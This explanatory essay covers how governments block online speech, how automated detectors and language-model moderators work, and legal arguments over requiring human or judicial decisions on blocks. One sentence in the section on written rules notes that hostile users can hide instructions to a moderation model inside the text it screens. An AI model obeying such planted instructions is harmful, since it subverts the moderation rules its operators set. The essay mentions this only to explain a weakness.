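# Automated blocking of online speech by governments and the case for human oversight

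## How governments block online speech and where machines take part

Governments restrict online speech by blocking websites, ordering companies to remove posts, and passing laws that push companies to screen what their users publish. Lenz, Volpert and colleagues (2026) compared 20 countries in *Digital Control* and found that democracies restrict speech mainly through law and regulation, while the most restrictive states keep people off the internet altogether.

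Governments now use software for much of their blocking of online speech. The software can pick a post out of millions, score it against a rule and block it before anyone has looked at it. Lawyers, officials and free-speech groups disagree about whether a state may ever silence someone that way.

Blocking makes content unreachable from a country or network while it still exists at its source. Removal deletes or withholds the content at the service that hosts it. Both usually depend on an intermediary, a company that carries or hosts other people's speech, such as an internet provider or a social media platform.

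### Three routes

A government can block speech at the network level by giving internet providers a list of IP addresses, the numerical addresses of servers, and requiring their routers to drop all traffic to them. Hall, Aaron and colleagues, in *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, a technical reference for people who design internet protocols, describe the method as crude but extremely effective, because a user can get round it only by sending traffic through another machine. It often blocks unrelated sites too, since they can share an address with the target. It also works poorly against services that spread their content over hundreds or thousands of addresses. Russia's communications regulator tried to block the messaging app Telegram by IP address in 2018 and failed, as Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram* recounts.

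Blocking by domain name works one step earlier, when the domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into a numerical address. A provider can return a false address for a banned name, or none at all. According to Hall and colleagues, European countries commonly use this method against child abuse images, online gambling and copyright infringement. Users can get around it by switching to a DNS server outside the government's control. Mistakes can have wide effects. In January 2014, a misconfigured Chinese filter sent every request passing through it to a single domain, causing what may have been the largest internet outage in history.

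Deep packet inspection, the most powerful and most expensive network method, examines the traffic itself as well as the address on it. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) explains that encryption limits this inspection by hiding the full address of a web page. The name of the site usually remains visible when the connection opens, so an operator can tell that someone is visiting a video site but not which video they are watching. A government that wants to block one post must therefore block the whole platform or go to the company that runs it.

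The second route is to go to the company. A removal order is a binding instruction from a state body to an intermediary to remove or block specific content. India's government issues these orders under Section 69A of its Information Technology Act, and Turkey sends platforms large numbers of them. International platforms often comply by withholding the post only in the country that issued the order.

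Under the third route, the state makes platforms responsible for what users publish and leaves them to find the offending material, rather than identifying specific posts itself. China does this openly, threatening platforms with heavy fines and the loss of their operating licences. Elsewhere, the pressure can come from deadlines. Bukovska (2020), in *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression*, links platforms' growing use of AI to state demands that they remove content within very short periods, citing Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 as one example. Some platforms respond with upload filters, software that screens content before publication and can block it.

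Laws can lead platforms to automate moderation without mentioning automation. The Global Network Initiative's *Content Moderation, Human Rights Due Diligence, and Government Demands* (2025), which draws on discussions among companies, academics and rights groups, observes that laws in several jurisdictions require platforms to reduce content-related risks proactively. This likely means more automated screening. Such laws may mention free expression, but their enforcement provisions tend to prioritize moderation, so a cautious company has reason to remove too much. Barnes and colleagues also trace how a purpose becomes a law, then a regulation, a company policy and finally a working system, and warn that each step can have unintended effects.

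### One post, six steps

Suppose a reporter uploads half a minute of a militant group's propaganda video, with a caption explaining how the group recruits teenagers. The law of her country bans terrorist propaganda but exempts news reporting. There are six steps between the upload and the end of the case.

1. Detection. Someone or something picks the clip out of the stream. It may be a user who complains, a police officer who searches, or a program: Lenz and colleagues describe automated "Cyber Crawling" in Indonesia that looks for undesirable content.
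2. Legal judgment. Does this clip, with this caption, break the law, or does the exemption cover it?
3. Decision. Even if the clip is unlawful, the authority may prosecute, block, or leave it alone, and a block may cover one country or the whole world.
4. Execution. The platform's servers withhold the clip, or a provider's equipment drops the traffic. Machines nearly always do this part.
5. Notice. The reporter learns what happened and why, or she finds out from puzzled readers. Companies already use language models to draft these messages, the Global Network Initiative reports. In Russia, blocks by packet inspection appear in no public register.
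6. Appeal. She asks someone to look again. Language models now help companies to manage appeals too, although EFF, an American digital-rights group, argued in 2026 that human moderators should decide them.

Any of the six steps can be automated, so a government can truthfully say that people work in its system even when nobody watched the reporter's clip before it was removed. A lawyer approved the rule, an analyst maintains the list of banned files, and a clerk will read her appeal next week. In another system, software flags the clip, an officer watches it, reads the caption and orders the removal, and software carries out the order. Software finds and deletes the clip in both systems, but a person decides whether to remove it only in the second.

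A block is fully automated if it takes effect before any person has judged the particular item. The definition concerns the legal judgment and the decision to block, so an automatic crawler or router does not by itself make a block fully automated. A block that meets the definition is still fully automated if a person later reviews it on appeal.

The definition depends on whether a person has judged "that particular item". If an analyst once judged the full propaganda video and a program then removes the reporter's excerpt because it matches, her post is a new item that no person has judged. An official who studies one website and bans its IP address has judged that site but not the others at the same address. An officer who approves a list of 500 links without opening them has not judged any of them. Human review means that a person examines the item and has the power to overrule the machine.

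Governments also differ in when they act, whether a machine or an official makes the decision. Prior restraint stops speech before a court has found it unlawful, while later punishment lets the speech appear and then brings the speaker to court. Lenz and colleagues give the examples of Vietnam, where authorities vet songs and artworks before release, and Thailand, which relies heavily on prosecution and where police in 2024 arrested two journalists who had covered anti-monarchy graffiti. Prosecution also frightens people into silence, but it leaves the words in public view for a time, and in an ordinary criminal trial the state has to prove its case. Under prior restraint, the audience may never learn what was blocked, and the speaker has to seek a hearing.

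An upload filter that enforces a state's rule is the clearest automated form of prior restraint. Removing a post ten minutes after publication is also prior restraint if no court has ruled on it. So is an official's order to block a post, even if the official has reviewed it carefully, which is why some critics would accept a human decision only if a judge made it.

### How the detectors work

The simplest detector checks traffic or text against a list of banned addresses, domain names or keywords. This is fast and takes little computing power, but the program cannot determine what a listed page currently contains or in what sense a writer used a listed word. A filter for the word "sex" will block a clinic's advice page as well as pornography.

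Hash-matching relies on a list of banned files, just as address blocking relies on a list of banned addresses. A program reduces each file to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares it with those of the banned files. For images and video, the comparison is loose enough that slightly altered copies still match. The method cannot detect new material or determine why someone posted a file, so the reporter's clip could be wrongly removed even if the match is correct. The Global Network Initiative reports that hash-matching and keyword filters routinely take down lawful speech, including documentation of abuses.

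Trained classifiers can assess material that no one has seen before. Developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not, and the program learns which features go with which label. It then gives each new piece of content a score. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content C violates a policy P. The operator picks a threshold and acts on everything that scores above it. A post that scores 0.80 stays up if the threshold is 0.95 but comes down if it is 0.70, even though the law is the same. Whoever chooses the threshold therefore decides how much lawful speech the system will remove in order to catch more unlawful speech.

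A classifier's score is not a legal finding. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is never given the rule itself. It infers a boundary from labelled examples and must be retrained when the rule changes. According to the Global Network Initiative, such tools do fairly well when the image or text alone is enough to decide, as with nudity. They do much worse when the decision depends on information outside the post, as with misinformation.

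Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, read a written rule alongside a post and judge whether the post breaks it, often giving reasons. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the rule. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss-safeguard models for this purpose in October 2025, it acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still outperform them, and that running them on all of a platform's content would take too much time and computing power. OpenAI itself used small, fast classifiers to choose which content the larger model would examine.

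Automated screening was already getting cheaper by the end of 2025. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that applies written policies and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Across seven areas of harm, it equalled or beat the accuracy of the leading models of the time at one per cent of their size. A ministry would not need a large laboratory to screen posts against its own written policy.

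A language model can at least take the reporter's caption into account, which a hash match cannot. Some systems also give the model information about the account. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* includes the account's name, biography, country and recent posts. This helps when meaning depends on the speaker, as when people reclaim a slur once used against them, but the system can still fail. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models handle reclaimed slurs, distinguishes between failures where the policy does not allow for reclaimed use and failures where the model does not follow a policy that does.

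A written rule also controls the model less than it seems to. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter the decision on identical content. That alone is a problem for a state, because an engineer's paraphrase of the text legislators voted on may produce different decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer's instructions to the model take priority over a moderation rule, and that a hostile user can hide instructions to the model in the text it is screening. The paper concludes that these models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for its output.

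### Where the state ends and the platform begins

Private companies do most automated moderation. Neumann and colleagues describe classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people review edge cases and appeals and label training data. When a platform removes a post under its own rules, the user may be able to post the same thing elsewhere. A state block, by contrast, has the force of law and can cover every provider in the country. In the United States, the First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies.

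Officials can blur that line without issuing an order. In October 2025 Apple removed Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of US immigration agents at work, and Facebook disabled a Chicago group with a similar purpose. Apple had reviewed and approved the app the month before, but cited its ban on "mean-spirited" content when removing it, according to FIRE's *Rosado et al v. Bondi et al*, an account by the free-speech group that brought the resulting lawsuit. The *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026) relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that officials may not do indirectly what the law bars them from doing directly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment in Getting Apple and Google to Block* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Chicago held in April 2026 that the government had likely violated the First Amendment.

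American law tries to draw the line at threats, as a settlement reached the month before shows. The settlement bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening five named social media services with punishment unless they suppress protected speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree*. Officials may still send the companies information and call a post false, as long as they make no threat.

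Many arrangements between governments and companies fall somewhere between a threat and a tip. Hall and colleagues write that Google and Microsoft agreed to block more than 100,000 search queries in Britain to help combat abuse after the government threatened litigation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, Ireland's central bank is a "trusted flagger", which means platforms must prioritize its reports of suspected fraud. The Global Network Initiative describes a less visible possibility, in which governments supply standards that companies build into their moderation models. A speaker whose post was removed this way would see only that it had broken the platform's rules, and would have no government order to challenge.

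### Four positions

One view is that a person must examine every item before the state blocks it, because only a person can weigh the context and be held responsible for mistakes. Others say a court should decide, because an official who wants the speech removed is a poor judge of whether it is lawful. A more permissive view is that machines may, under strict conditions, block some narrowly defined content, such as copies of files already found illegal. The most permissive view is that states should automate blocking because harmful material spreads faster than people can read it.

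These disagreements are about principle, but each position also depends on factual assumptions that evidence could disprove. The relevant facts include how often detectors are wrong when nearly everything they screen is lawful, and whether they can recognise deception, where the offence may lie in a claim being false and not in anything visible in the post. The case for human decision depends on reviewers actually checking what the machine proposes, while the case for speed requires that notice and appeal can correct a wrongful block while the speech still matters. It also matters whether governments suppress more speech when blocking takes almost no effort than they did when each block took up an official's time.

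## The case that a person must decide every block

People who want a human to decide every block would ban only fully automated blocking. Software could still search for suspect posts, rank them, translate them for the official who will read them, and carry out the blocks the official approves.

Most supporters, then, want to ban automated decisions but keep automated detection. Under the rule, a program could flag the reporter's propaganda clip, but a person would have to decide whether to take it down. One reason to keep detection is to spare human moderators, who often review horrific material for little pay and with great harm to their mental health. EFF, a severe critic of automated moderation, names this as its main benefit.

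Supporters give four arguments for the rule, about context, reasons, cost and disobedience. A government could fully rebut one without rebutting the others.

### Context and intent

Whether speech is unlawful often depends on who is speaking, to whom and why. The same clip can recruit for a militant group when one account posts it and inform the public when another does. Supporters of human review argue that machines misjudge such differences, so a person has to make the decision. EFF describes the failures of automated moderation as a predictable result of using machines for complex judgments about language, culture, context and identity.

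These judgments are hard for people too. In June 1971, three US Supreme Court justices complained that the court had less than a week to decide whether the government could stop two newspapers from publishing a damning report on the Vietnam War. *The digital prior restraint* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) contrasts their unease with the speed of today's upload filters, which make millions of decisions about speech. Most uploads are much easier to judge than that case, but a filter can set the hard ones aside only if someone has built it to do so.

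The obvious objection is that the claim about machines is out of date. Older moderation software matched patterns, but by August 2023 OpenAI was already promoting GPT-4 for moderation decisions, promising more consistent labels and less work for human moderators, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* An industry specialist told Big Think that machines can now do something functionally equivalent to a person reading a document and responding to it. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than GPT-4. They should be compared with a real official, who may have several hundred posts to review, a minute for each and a poor grasp of the dialect. A model can read the whole thread in the original language, and the official will not necessarily make better decisions.

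Requiring a person to decide can lead to more mistakes if the software is more accurate. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020), a critical study of the idea by an American law professor, gives the example of Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city stopped using a machine-learning tool to identify defective water pipes and went back to having people decide. They found defective pipes at a far lower rate than the tool had. The equivalent for speech would be an official who removes more lawful posts than the software would have.

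But Huq also recounts a case that supports human review. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance. No one found the error until one conscientious person looked into the result.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the flaws of human decision-making do not by themselves justify handing decisions to machines, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. This argument has some force when an official must decide whether a grieving father's post is a threat, but very little when the question is whether two files contain the same video.

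Another reply is that the missing context often lies outside the post. If a man writes "Saturday, at the station", even a skilled reader cannot tell from the post whether he means a protest or an attack. Someone has to ask him or the people who know him. An official with a minute per post will not ask, and software could send the question. The example supports a rule against blocking an ambiguous post before hearing from its author, but it does not show that a human must be the one who hears from him.

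A single model used across a country will also misread the same phrase every time it appears, whereas officials misread posts in different ways. That is a good reason to test the model and have people check samples of its work, but a weaker reason to have them check everything.

The argument from context weakens as models improve, at a pace that depends on the kind of speech. It still applies to cases that have no settled answer for a machine to predict. For example, courts and parliament may not yet have decided whether a new kind of satire counts as an insult to the president, and whoever decides is partly making the law. An essay in The Conversation in January 2024 argued that no settled formula exists for what a society should outlaw, so the decision has to be made openly and remain subject to appeal. A model might predict very well what officials would say about the satire, but that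 would not by itself give it the authority to decide.

### Reasons from someone who can answer for them

Brown (2026) argues in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* that freedom of expression gets most of its value from communication, because people speak to influence others, form relationships and show who they are, all of which require an audience. Supporters of requiring a human decision say that a state that takes away a speaker's audience owes the speaker reasons, and that those reasons must come from someone a superior can question, a court can overrule and an employer can dismiss.

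Citron (2008) gave this argument its procedural form in *Technological Due Process*, before machine learning was common in government. Under American administrative law, an agency makes general rules in public, where anyone may comment, and applies them to individuals after giving notice and a chance to be heard. Citron argues that automated systems make and apply rules at the same time, without the safeguards of either procedure. Programmers inevitably alter a rule when they turn it into code, and the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the change. The individual gets no meaningful notice, and the officer who hears the complaint tends to presume that the computer is right.

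The reporter could run into both problems. Her parliament exempted "news reporting", and an engineer has to turn that phrase into something a program can check, perhaps a list of registered news outlets. She is not on the list because she is a freelancer. Nobody voted on the list, and the notice she receives mentions only terrorist propaganda.

Citron also explains why the ordinary legal test may not support her argument. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefits. Working out how a computer system reached its results has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many corrected decisions, so the inquiry can look too expensive in any single case.

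Another objection is that officials often give no reasons, as with Russia's unregistered blocks, whereas a language model can write a specific explanation for every blocked post within seconds, in the speaker's own language. Huq concludes that a person's interest in taking part in a decision and receiving reasons could not justify a general right to a human decision. Human minds are also opaque, and an official's stated reason may not be the real one.

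Supporters of human review answer that an official who gives a reason commits herself to it. If she blocks a freelance reporter's clip and writes that its caption does not count as journalism, her superior can ask whether she believes that, and the next freelancer can demand the same treatment. A model can produce the same sentence without anyone having taken that position. A minister could accept responsibility for all the model's decisions, as ministers already do for departments whose files they never read, but would be answering for the system as a whole and could not explain why this clip was blocked.

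This reply is persuasive only if the official does the reasoning. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends an outcome. A referee who agrees only has to sign the decision and issue it, but one who disagrees has to revise it, and the state employment department then investigates the discrepancy. A blocking system built this way would formally satisfy the rule even if officials only signed reasons written by software. Experiments on human reviewers give some idea of how often they would disagree with the software.

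The rule has to cover every block so that ordinary people also get the human review that celebrities may already have. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' exemption from automated decisions, and finds it in content moderation, where most users get bulk estimates and a select few get human review.

Better detectors do little to weaken this argument, since a speaker can still ask why the state blocked a post even when the block was correct. The argument is weaker on timing, because a person who examined the case an hour after the block could give reasons and answer for them just as well. Supporters who say a person must decide before the block need to show that the hour's delay matters.

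### Labour as a limit on censorship

A state that needs an official to read each post can block only as many posts as its officials have time to read. Suppose each official spends five minutes on a post and reads for six hours a day. Each can review 72 posts a day, so a thousand officials can review 72,000. To review ten times as many, the ministry must hire and pay nine thousand more people, some of whom may refuse an order or talk to a journalist. A ministry with an automated system only has to buy more computing power.

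*The right to break the law* (Custers, 2023) describes the same limit in criminal justice. Police and prosecutors lack the resources to pursue every case, so they choose which to pursue, and minor offences usually go unpunished. Technology largely removes this shortage. It also makes offences harder to overlook, because an agency can ignore an alert only by deciding to.

The shortage of officials' time to review content also protects criminals. A fraudster's fake investment page may stay online because nobody has had time to look at it, just as a dissident's post may. A government that fears its critics more than it cares about fraud victims will spend its few reviewing hours on the critics. Custers adds that when the authorities cannot follow up on offences, online platforms may block users themselves. A company then makes the decision, with no official involved.

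A supporter can answer that a government with a good case for more enforcement can publicly ask for a larger budget, and that having to ask is part of the protection. This works where a parliament really controls the budget. A supporter could also require human decisions only for contested speech and let machines block copies of files already found illegal. This is sensible, but it means giving up the claim that a person must decide *every* block.

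The promise to leave detection alone creates a harder problem. If software finds the post, summarizes it and drafts the order, an official may need only ten seconds to approve it. A person would still decide each block, but the same six hours would cover 2,160 posts instead of 72, a thirtyfold increase. Anyone who relies on the time needed for human review to limit blocking should therefore want a minimum time per item, a cap on the number of orders, or some restriction on detection itself.

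*Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement*, an American law review article, warns that government may soon be able to tell that a phone holds illegal content without searching it. Government could then detect and punish every offence without violating the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Requiring a person to make the final decision would not remove that power.

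Some evidence suggests that requiring a human step can still slow an automated system. Custers cites research on systems that read licence plates, which often produced so many alerts that officers switched them off because they could not follow them all up. A human step would probably slow blocking less, since approving a block takes only a click, while following up an alert about a car takes an officer on the road. Better detectors would reduce the delay further because officials would spend less time correcting mistakes. The argument that automation makes blocking too easy therefore gets stronger as detectors improve, because less is left to slow a government down.

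### Disobedience that later proves right

People sometimes break a law that later turns out to be wrong, and their disobedience helps to change it. Mulligan (2008) raised the prospect of losing this way of changing the law in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, an early article on automated enforcement. Its examples include cameras that photograph cars running red lights and the music industry's web crawlers, which searched for illegal copies of songs. Custers, who builds on the article, holds that governments should consider how a technology would affect the development of the legal system before using it, even when it enforces a law better.

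Custers compares the development of law to evolution. Species adapt because their members vary, and legal systems adapt partly because some people break the rules and some officials let them. The best example is blasphemy law. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, as prosecutors turned to other things, and several, including Canada, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, have since repealed them. A filter installed in 1965 would have kept removing blasphemy until someone decided to switch it off.

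The same reasoning applies to conduct. In *The Value of Breaking the Law*, Schneier discusses Minnesota, which legalized same-sex marriage in 2013 although its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If the police had caught every offender since the 1850s, few voters would have known a gay couple, and it is hard to see how a majority would have come to support reform.

Blocking goes further than catching offenders because it prevents the offence. *(Im)Perfect Enforcement* (Calo, 2010) contrasts a traffic camera, which makes punishment more likely, with a speed bump, which makes speeding difficult or impossible. Enough preventive controls would make civil disobedience impossible. Rosa Parks could not have reached the front of the bus, and the tax that Henry David Thoreau refused to pay would have been taken from his wages. Courts would also have no offence to review.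 Blocking a post likewise keeps the public from seeing the forbidden words, so people cannot conclude that they were harmless.

Calo also raises the objection by asking, as the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has, whether we would really decline to switch off murder if we could. Nobody thinks society should leave some fraud undetected in case fraud turns out to be right. Custers concedes that most departures from the rules are not improvements and denies that people have a right to break the law. The argument therefore applies only to disobeying laws that might be mistaken, and no one can list those laws in advance.

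For speech, though, one can make a decent guess about which bans will later look wrong. Blasphemy, sedition and obscenity laws have often come to be seen as embarrassing. People also often use banned political and religious speech to argue that the ban is wrong, while copies of child abuse images play no part in such arguments. The case for human discretion is therefore much stronger for political, religious and moral speech than for fraud or abuse images.

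A block can keep an idea from the general public even if determined readers get around it, so Bambauer (2012) rejects the argument that imperfect enforcement makes online censorship harmless. Few internet users employ circumvention tools, even in authoritarian countries, and China manages to block access to most content on taboo subjects. Using such a tool can also draw the authorities' attention.

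Requiring a human decision does not guarantee room for disobedience, because a zealous official can enforce a bad law as strictly as a filter. The hope is that among thousands of officials, some will hesitate, give a case low priority or look away, and that their reluctance will show that the law is losing support. A government could program a model to be lenient, but only if it chose to, and as its detectors improve, less banned speech will get through by accident.

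### If the detector were perfect

If a detector agreed with the country's highest court about every post, the argument from context would lose almost all its force. The other three arguments would still hold, and two of them would be stronger. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* makes the general point that even if we could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that we should.

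Llansó (2020) argues in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem* that a filter that screens speech before publication remains a prior restraint however accurate it becomes. Vargas Penagos draws on older American scholarship to explain why lawyers fear such restraints. The speaker has to take the initiative to get permission or lift a ban. The restraint also delays publication, which can make news worthless. And the censor judges speech before it has had any effect, so the judgment rests partly on speculation about harm. These objections support deciding before the block rather than an hour after it, which the argument about reasons did not.

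They also support a broader conclusion than advocates of a human decision may want. Under the old licensing systems, as Vargas Penagos describes them, the censor was an official who approved or rejected a publication, often without a hearing. The official might be blamed if approved material caused harm, and so had a reason to refuse. Requiring an official to decide every block recreates this arrangement. Someone convinced by Llansó's thesis has grounds to oppose screening before publication altogether, or to demand a judge, but only weak grounds to accept a civil servant's decision as sufficient.

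European law is more permissive of prior restraint than Llansó's title might suggest. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1991 that such restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny" but are not forbidden outright. In 2023 it said that some automatic filtering or moderation after posting was desirable to identify clearly unlawful comments quickly. The American Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, prohibits prior censorship and allows only liability after publication.

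Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which a person could enforce in court. People design the software, choose its data and act on its output, so Huq thinks that claims to a human decision are about when people take part. Huq rejects accuracy, participation, reasoned and individual treatment, and harmful side effects as general justifications for such claims. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, sums up the position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

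People who support human decisions only because machines misread context should find this argument attractive, and more so every year. But Huq's study covers decisions that governments make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict outcomes, such as welfare and bail. It leaves out many questions that civil and criminal trials now resolve. Decisions about illegal speech fit both categories, because platforms have labelled millions of posts, but whether a particular post is incitement is traditionally decided at trial. How far Huq's criticism applies to blocking speech depends on which category one thinks is more important.

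### What the law asks for

The best-known legal right to a human decision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. On its face, this covers a government program that automatically deletes a citizen's post.

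Article 22 has considerable limits. It allows automated decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly accepted, or that EU or national law authorizes. A parliament can therefore permit automated blocking by passing a statute. The regulation guarantees a right to human intervention when a decision rests on a contract or consent, but when it rests on a statute, the regulation requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights and interests. As Huq notes, the regulation does not apply to criminal and security investigations, where much of the work on terrorist content takes place. A companion directive for police work also lets the law authorize automated decisions if the person can obtain human intervention.

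Article 22 protects only individuals whose personal data is processed, so it doesn't help a newspaper company whose site is blocked or the readers who wanted to see it. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that lawmakers left open what counts as a significant effect and how to judge the quality of a later human review. Because the article covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an official's signature might also seem enough to escape it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender relies heavily on it.

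Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the purposes of Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has failed to serve any of them. The paper recommends legal mechanisms that foster human agency and do not depend only on a person in the loop. International human rights law does not yet provide stronger support for the right. Shany (2023) treats the right to a human decision as a putative new right whose justification has yet to be established, and examines the moral claims, the analysis of the problem and the political support behind it.

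The main international statement on AI and speech, the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, does not require a person to decide each block. The free-expression experts of the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted it on 24 October 2025. They warn that AI moderation can lead to "over-removal, discrimination and censorship". They ask states to ensure that any restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim, is necessary and proportionate, and does not suppress legitimate political commentary or satire. States should also not use AI in ways that clearly undermine free expression, should examine the human rights record and risks of AI projects before buying from companies or working with them, and should set up bodies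 to test and oversee the technology.

The experts ask for human oversight of individual cases, but only from companies and only on appeal. They say a company should offer it when the content, the political or cultural conditions, or the severity of the measure requires closer attention to context. They also say users should always remain free to go to court.

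## The case that a court must decide

People who want a court to decide think that requiring an official's approval doesn't fix the main problem, because the official works for the body that wants the speech removed. A judge does not answer to that body and can hear the speaker before ruling. On this view, a timely court ruling on the censor's claim matters more than whether the censor is a person or a program.

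### A film in Baltimore

American courts worked out this position in cases about film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a Baltimore theatre owner who had shown the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the state's Board of Censors. Maryland admitted that the board would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway, and he challenged the whole licensing system.

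The board had no deadline. If it refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade a court that the film was lawful, and could not show it in the meantime. In the only reported case that recorded how long this took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six. The justices doubted that many exhibitors would sue. One film may not be worth a lawsuit to a single theatre, and a distributor can show it in most other states without trouble, so a wrongful ban may stand unchallenged.

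They also distrusted the board itself. "Because the censor's business is to censor", they reasoned, it may be less responsive to free expression than an independent court. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in all three reported cases. But three cases are few, and exhibitors probably sued over films for which they expected to win, so the reversals don't show how often the board was wrong.

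The U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state to require that films be submitted for licensing before they were shown, if the procedure had three safeguards. First, the censor must carry the burden of proving that the film is unprotected speech. Second, the censor must either license the film or go to court within a short fixed period, and any restraint before the court rules must only preserve the status quo and be as brief as a sound decision allows. Third, the procedure must assure the exhibitor of a prompt final decision by a judge. The justices cited as a model New York's procedure against obscene books, under which a judge held a hearing one day after the two sides had set out their dispute and ruled within two days of the hearing's end.

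In *Freedman*, the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system even though its censors were people. A state could therefore have a person make every blocking decision and still fall short of what *Freedman* requires.

### The same test for a classifier

Suppose a ministry runs a classifier over every public post in the country. Within three seconds, it blocks any post that scores 0.95 or more. It then notifies the author and tells her that she may sue.

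This system fails on the burden of proof, as Maryland's did, because the speaker has to start the case and win it. The score does not help the ministry. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, so that 95 of every 100 posts scoring 0.95 are unlawful, they don't identify the five lawful ones. The ministry could fix part of this by filing a case for every post it blocks, with evidence a judge can examine. Software could assemble the file, but the ministry would still have to persuade the judge.

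The block also has no end date. That is easy to fix, since a program can reliably release a post after, say, 72 hours unless a judge has ruled against it. Preserving the status quo is harder. Before a film opens, the status quo is that the public has not seen it. An upload filter that holds a post for a day preserves that state, but a classifier that removes a post while ten thousand people are reading it does not. The wording of the safeguard thus favours upload filters, the form of automated blocking that free-speech lawyers like least. But the justices were writing about films, which exhibitors schedule well in advance. A day's delay does a film little harm, but it makes a post calling people to a protest that afternoon useless.

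Software cannot provide a prompt decision by a judge. The ministry would need enough judges to hear every case before the deadline, or it would have to unblock the posts whose cases they had not heard. The number of judges would then limit how much the ministry could block, much as the number of officials does when a person has to decide.

So the classifier could be redesigned to meet the three safeguards, at least on paper, and still impose a fully automated block for up to 72 hours. Someone who insists on a human decision before any block should reject this design, but someone who insists only on a court might accept it. American judges might also reject it, because *Freedman* relied on the idea that films differ from other forms of expression. Justices Douglas and Black, who agreed with the result, would have allowed no censorship at all, however quick.

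### Letters instead of orders

A government can avoid these safeguards by never issuing an order. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned the Rhode Island Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which had no power to ban anything. The commission wrote to a book wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing publications it considered objectionable for readers under 18. It asked for cooperation and usually mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. Local police also received the lists, and an officer usually visited Silverstein soon afterwards to ask what he had done about the listed publications.

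Silverstein received at least 35 of these notices. He stopped taking orders for the listed titles, collected unsold copies from shops and returned them to the publishers, so adults could not buy them either. The lists included the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*, and the state's attorney general conceded that several of the titles were not legally obscene.

The Court treated the letters as censorship. It wrote that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" and that it had tolerated prior restraints only where a court supervised the system and could rule almost immediately. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the publishers were substantial businesses and could have asked a court for a ruling or waited to be prosecuted. But the letters went to wholesalers. A wholesaler loses little by dropping a few titles and has no strong reason to sue, and a platform with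 a billion posts loses even less by removing one.

The ruling left officials free to give distributors honest advice about the law. The recent American disputes over pressure on platforms also depend on the difference between advice and coercion. Automation makes this difference more important because software can send a platform thousands of "advisory" notices a day, far more than its staff could examine.

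### Pennsylvania's blocked websites

In 2002 Pennsylvania passed a law that let prosecutors seek court orders requiring internet providers to block child abuse images within five days or face criminal penalties. The providers wanted to avoid such orders, so the attorney general's office agreed to send them "informal notices" instead. It sent about 470 between April 2002 and September 2003, and no judge saw any of them beforehand.

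An agent looked at every targeted page, but the providers mostly blocked whole IP addresses or domain names. The District Court, E.D. Pennsylvania, found in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004) that the providers had cut off more than 1,190,000 innocent sites to block fewer than 400 illegal ones. The count is rough, and it leaves out some 500,000 more innocent sites at a Spanish hosting service. One of the blocked sites belonged to a rural community centre, whose webmaster spent eight days trying to find out why she could not open it. More than 15,000 other sites shared its IP address.

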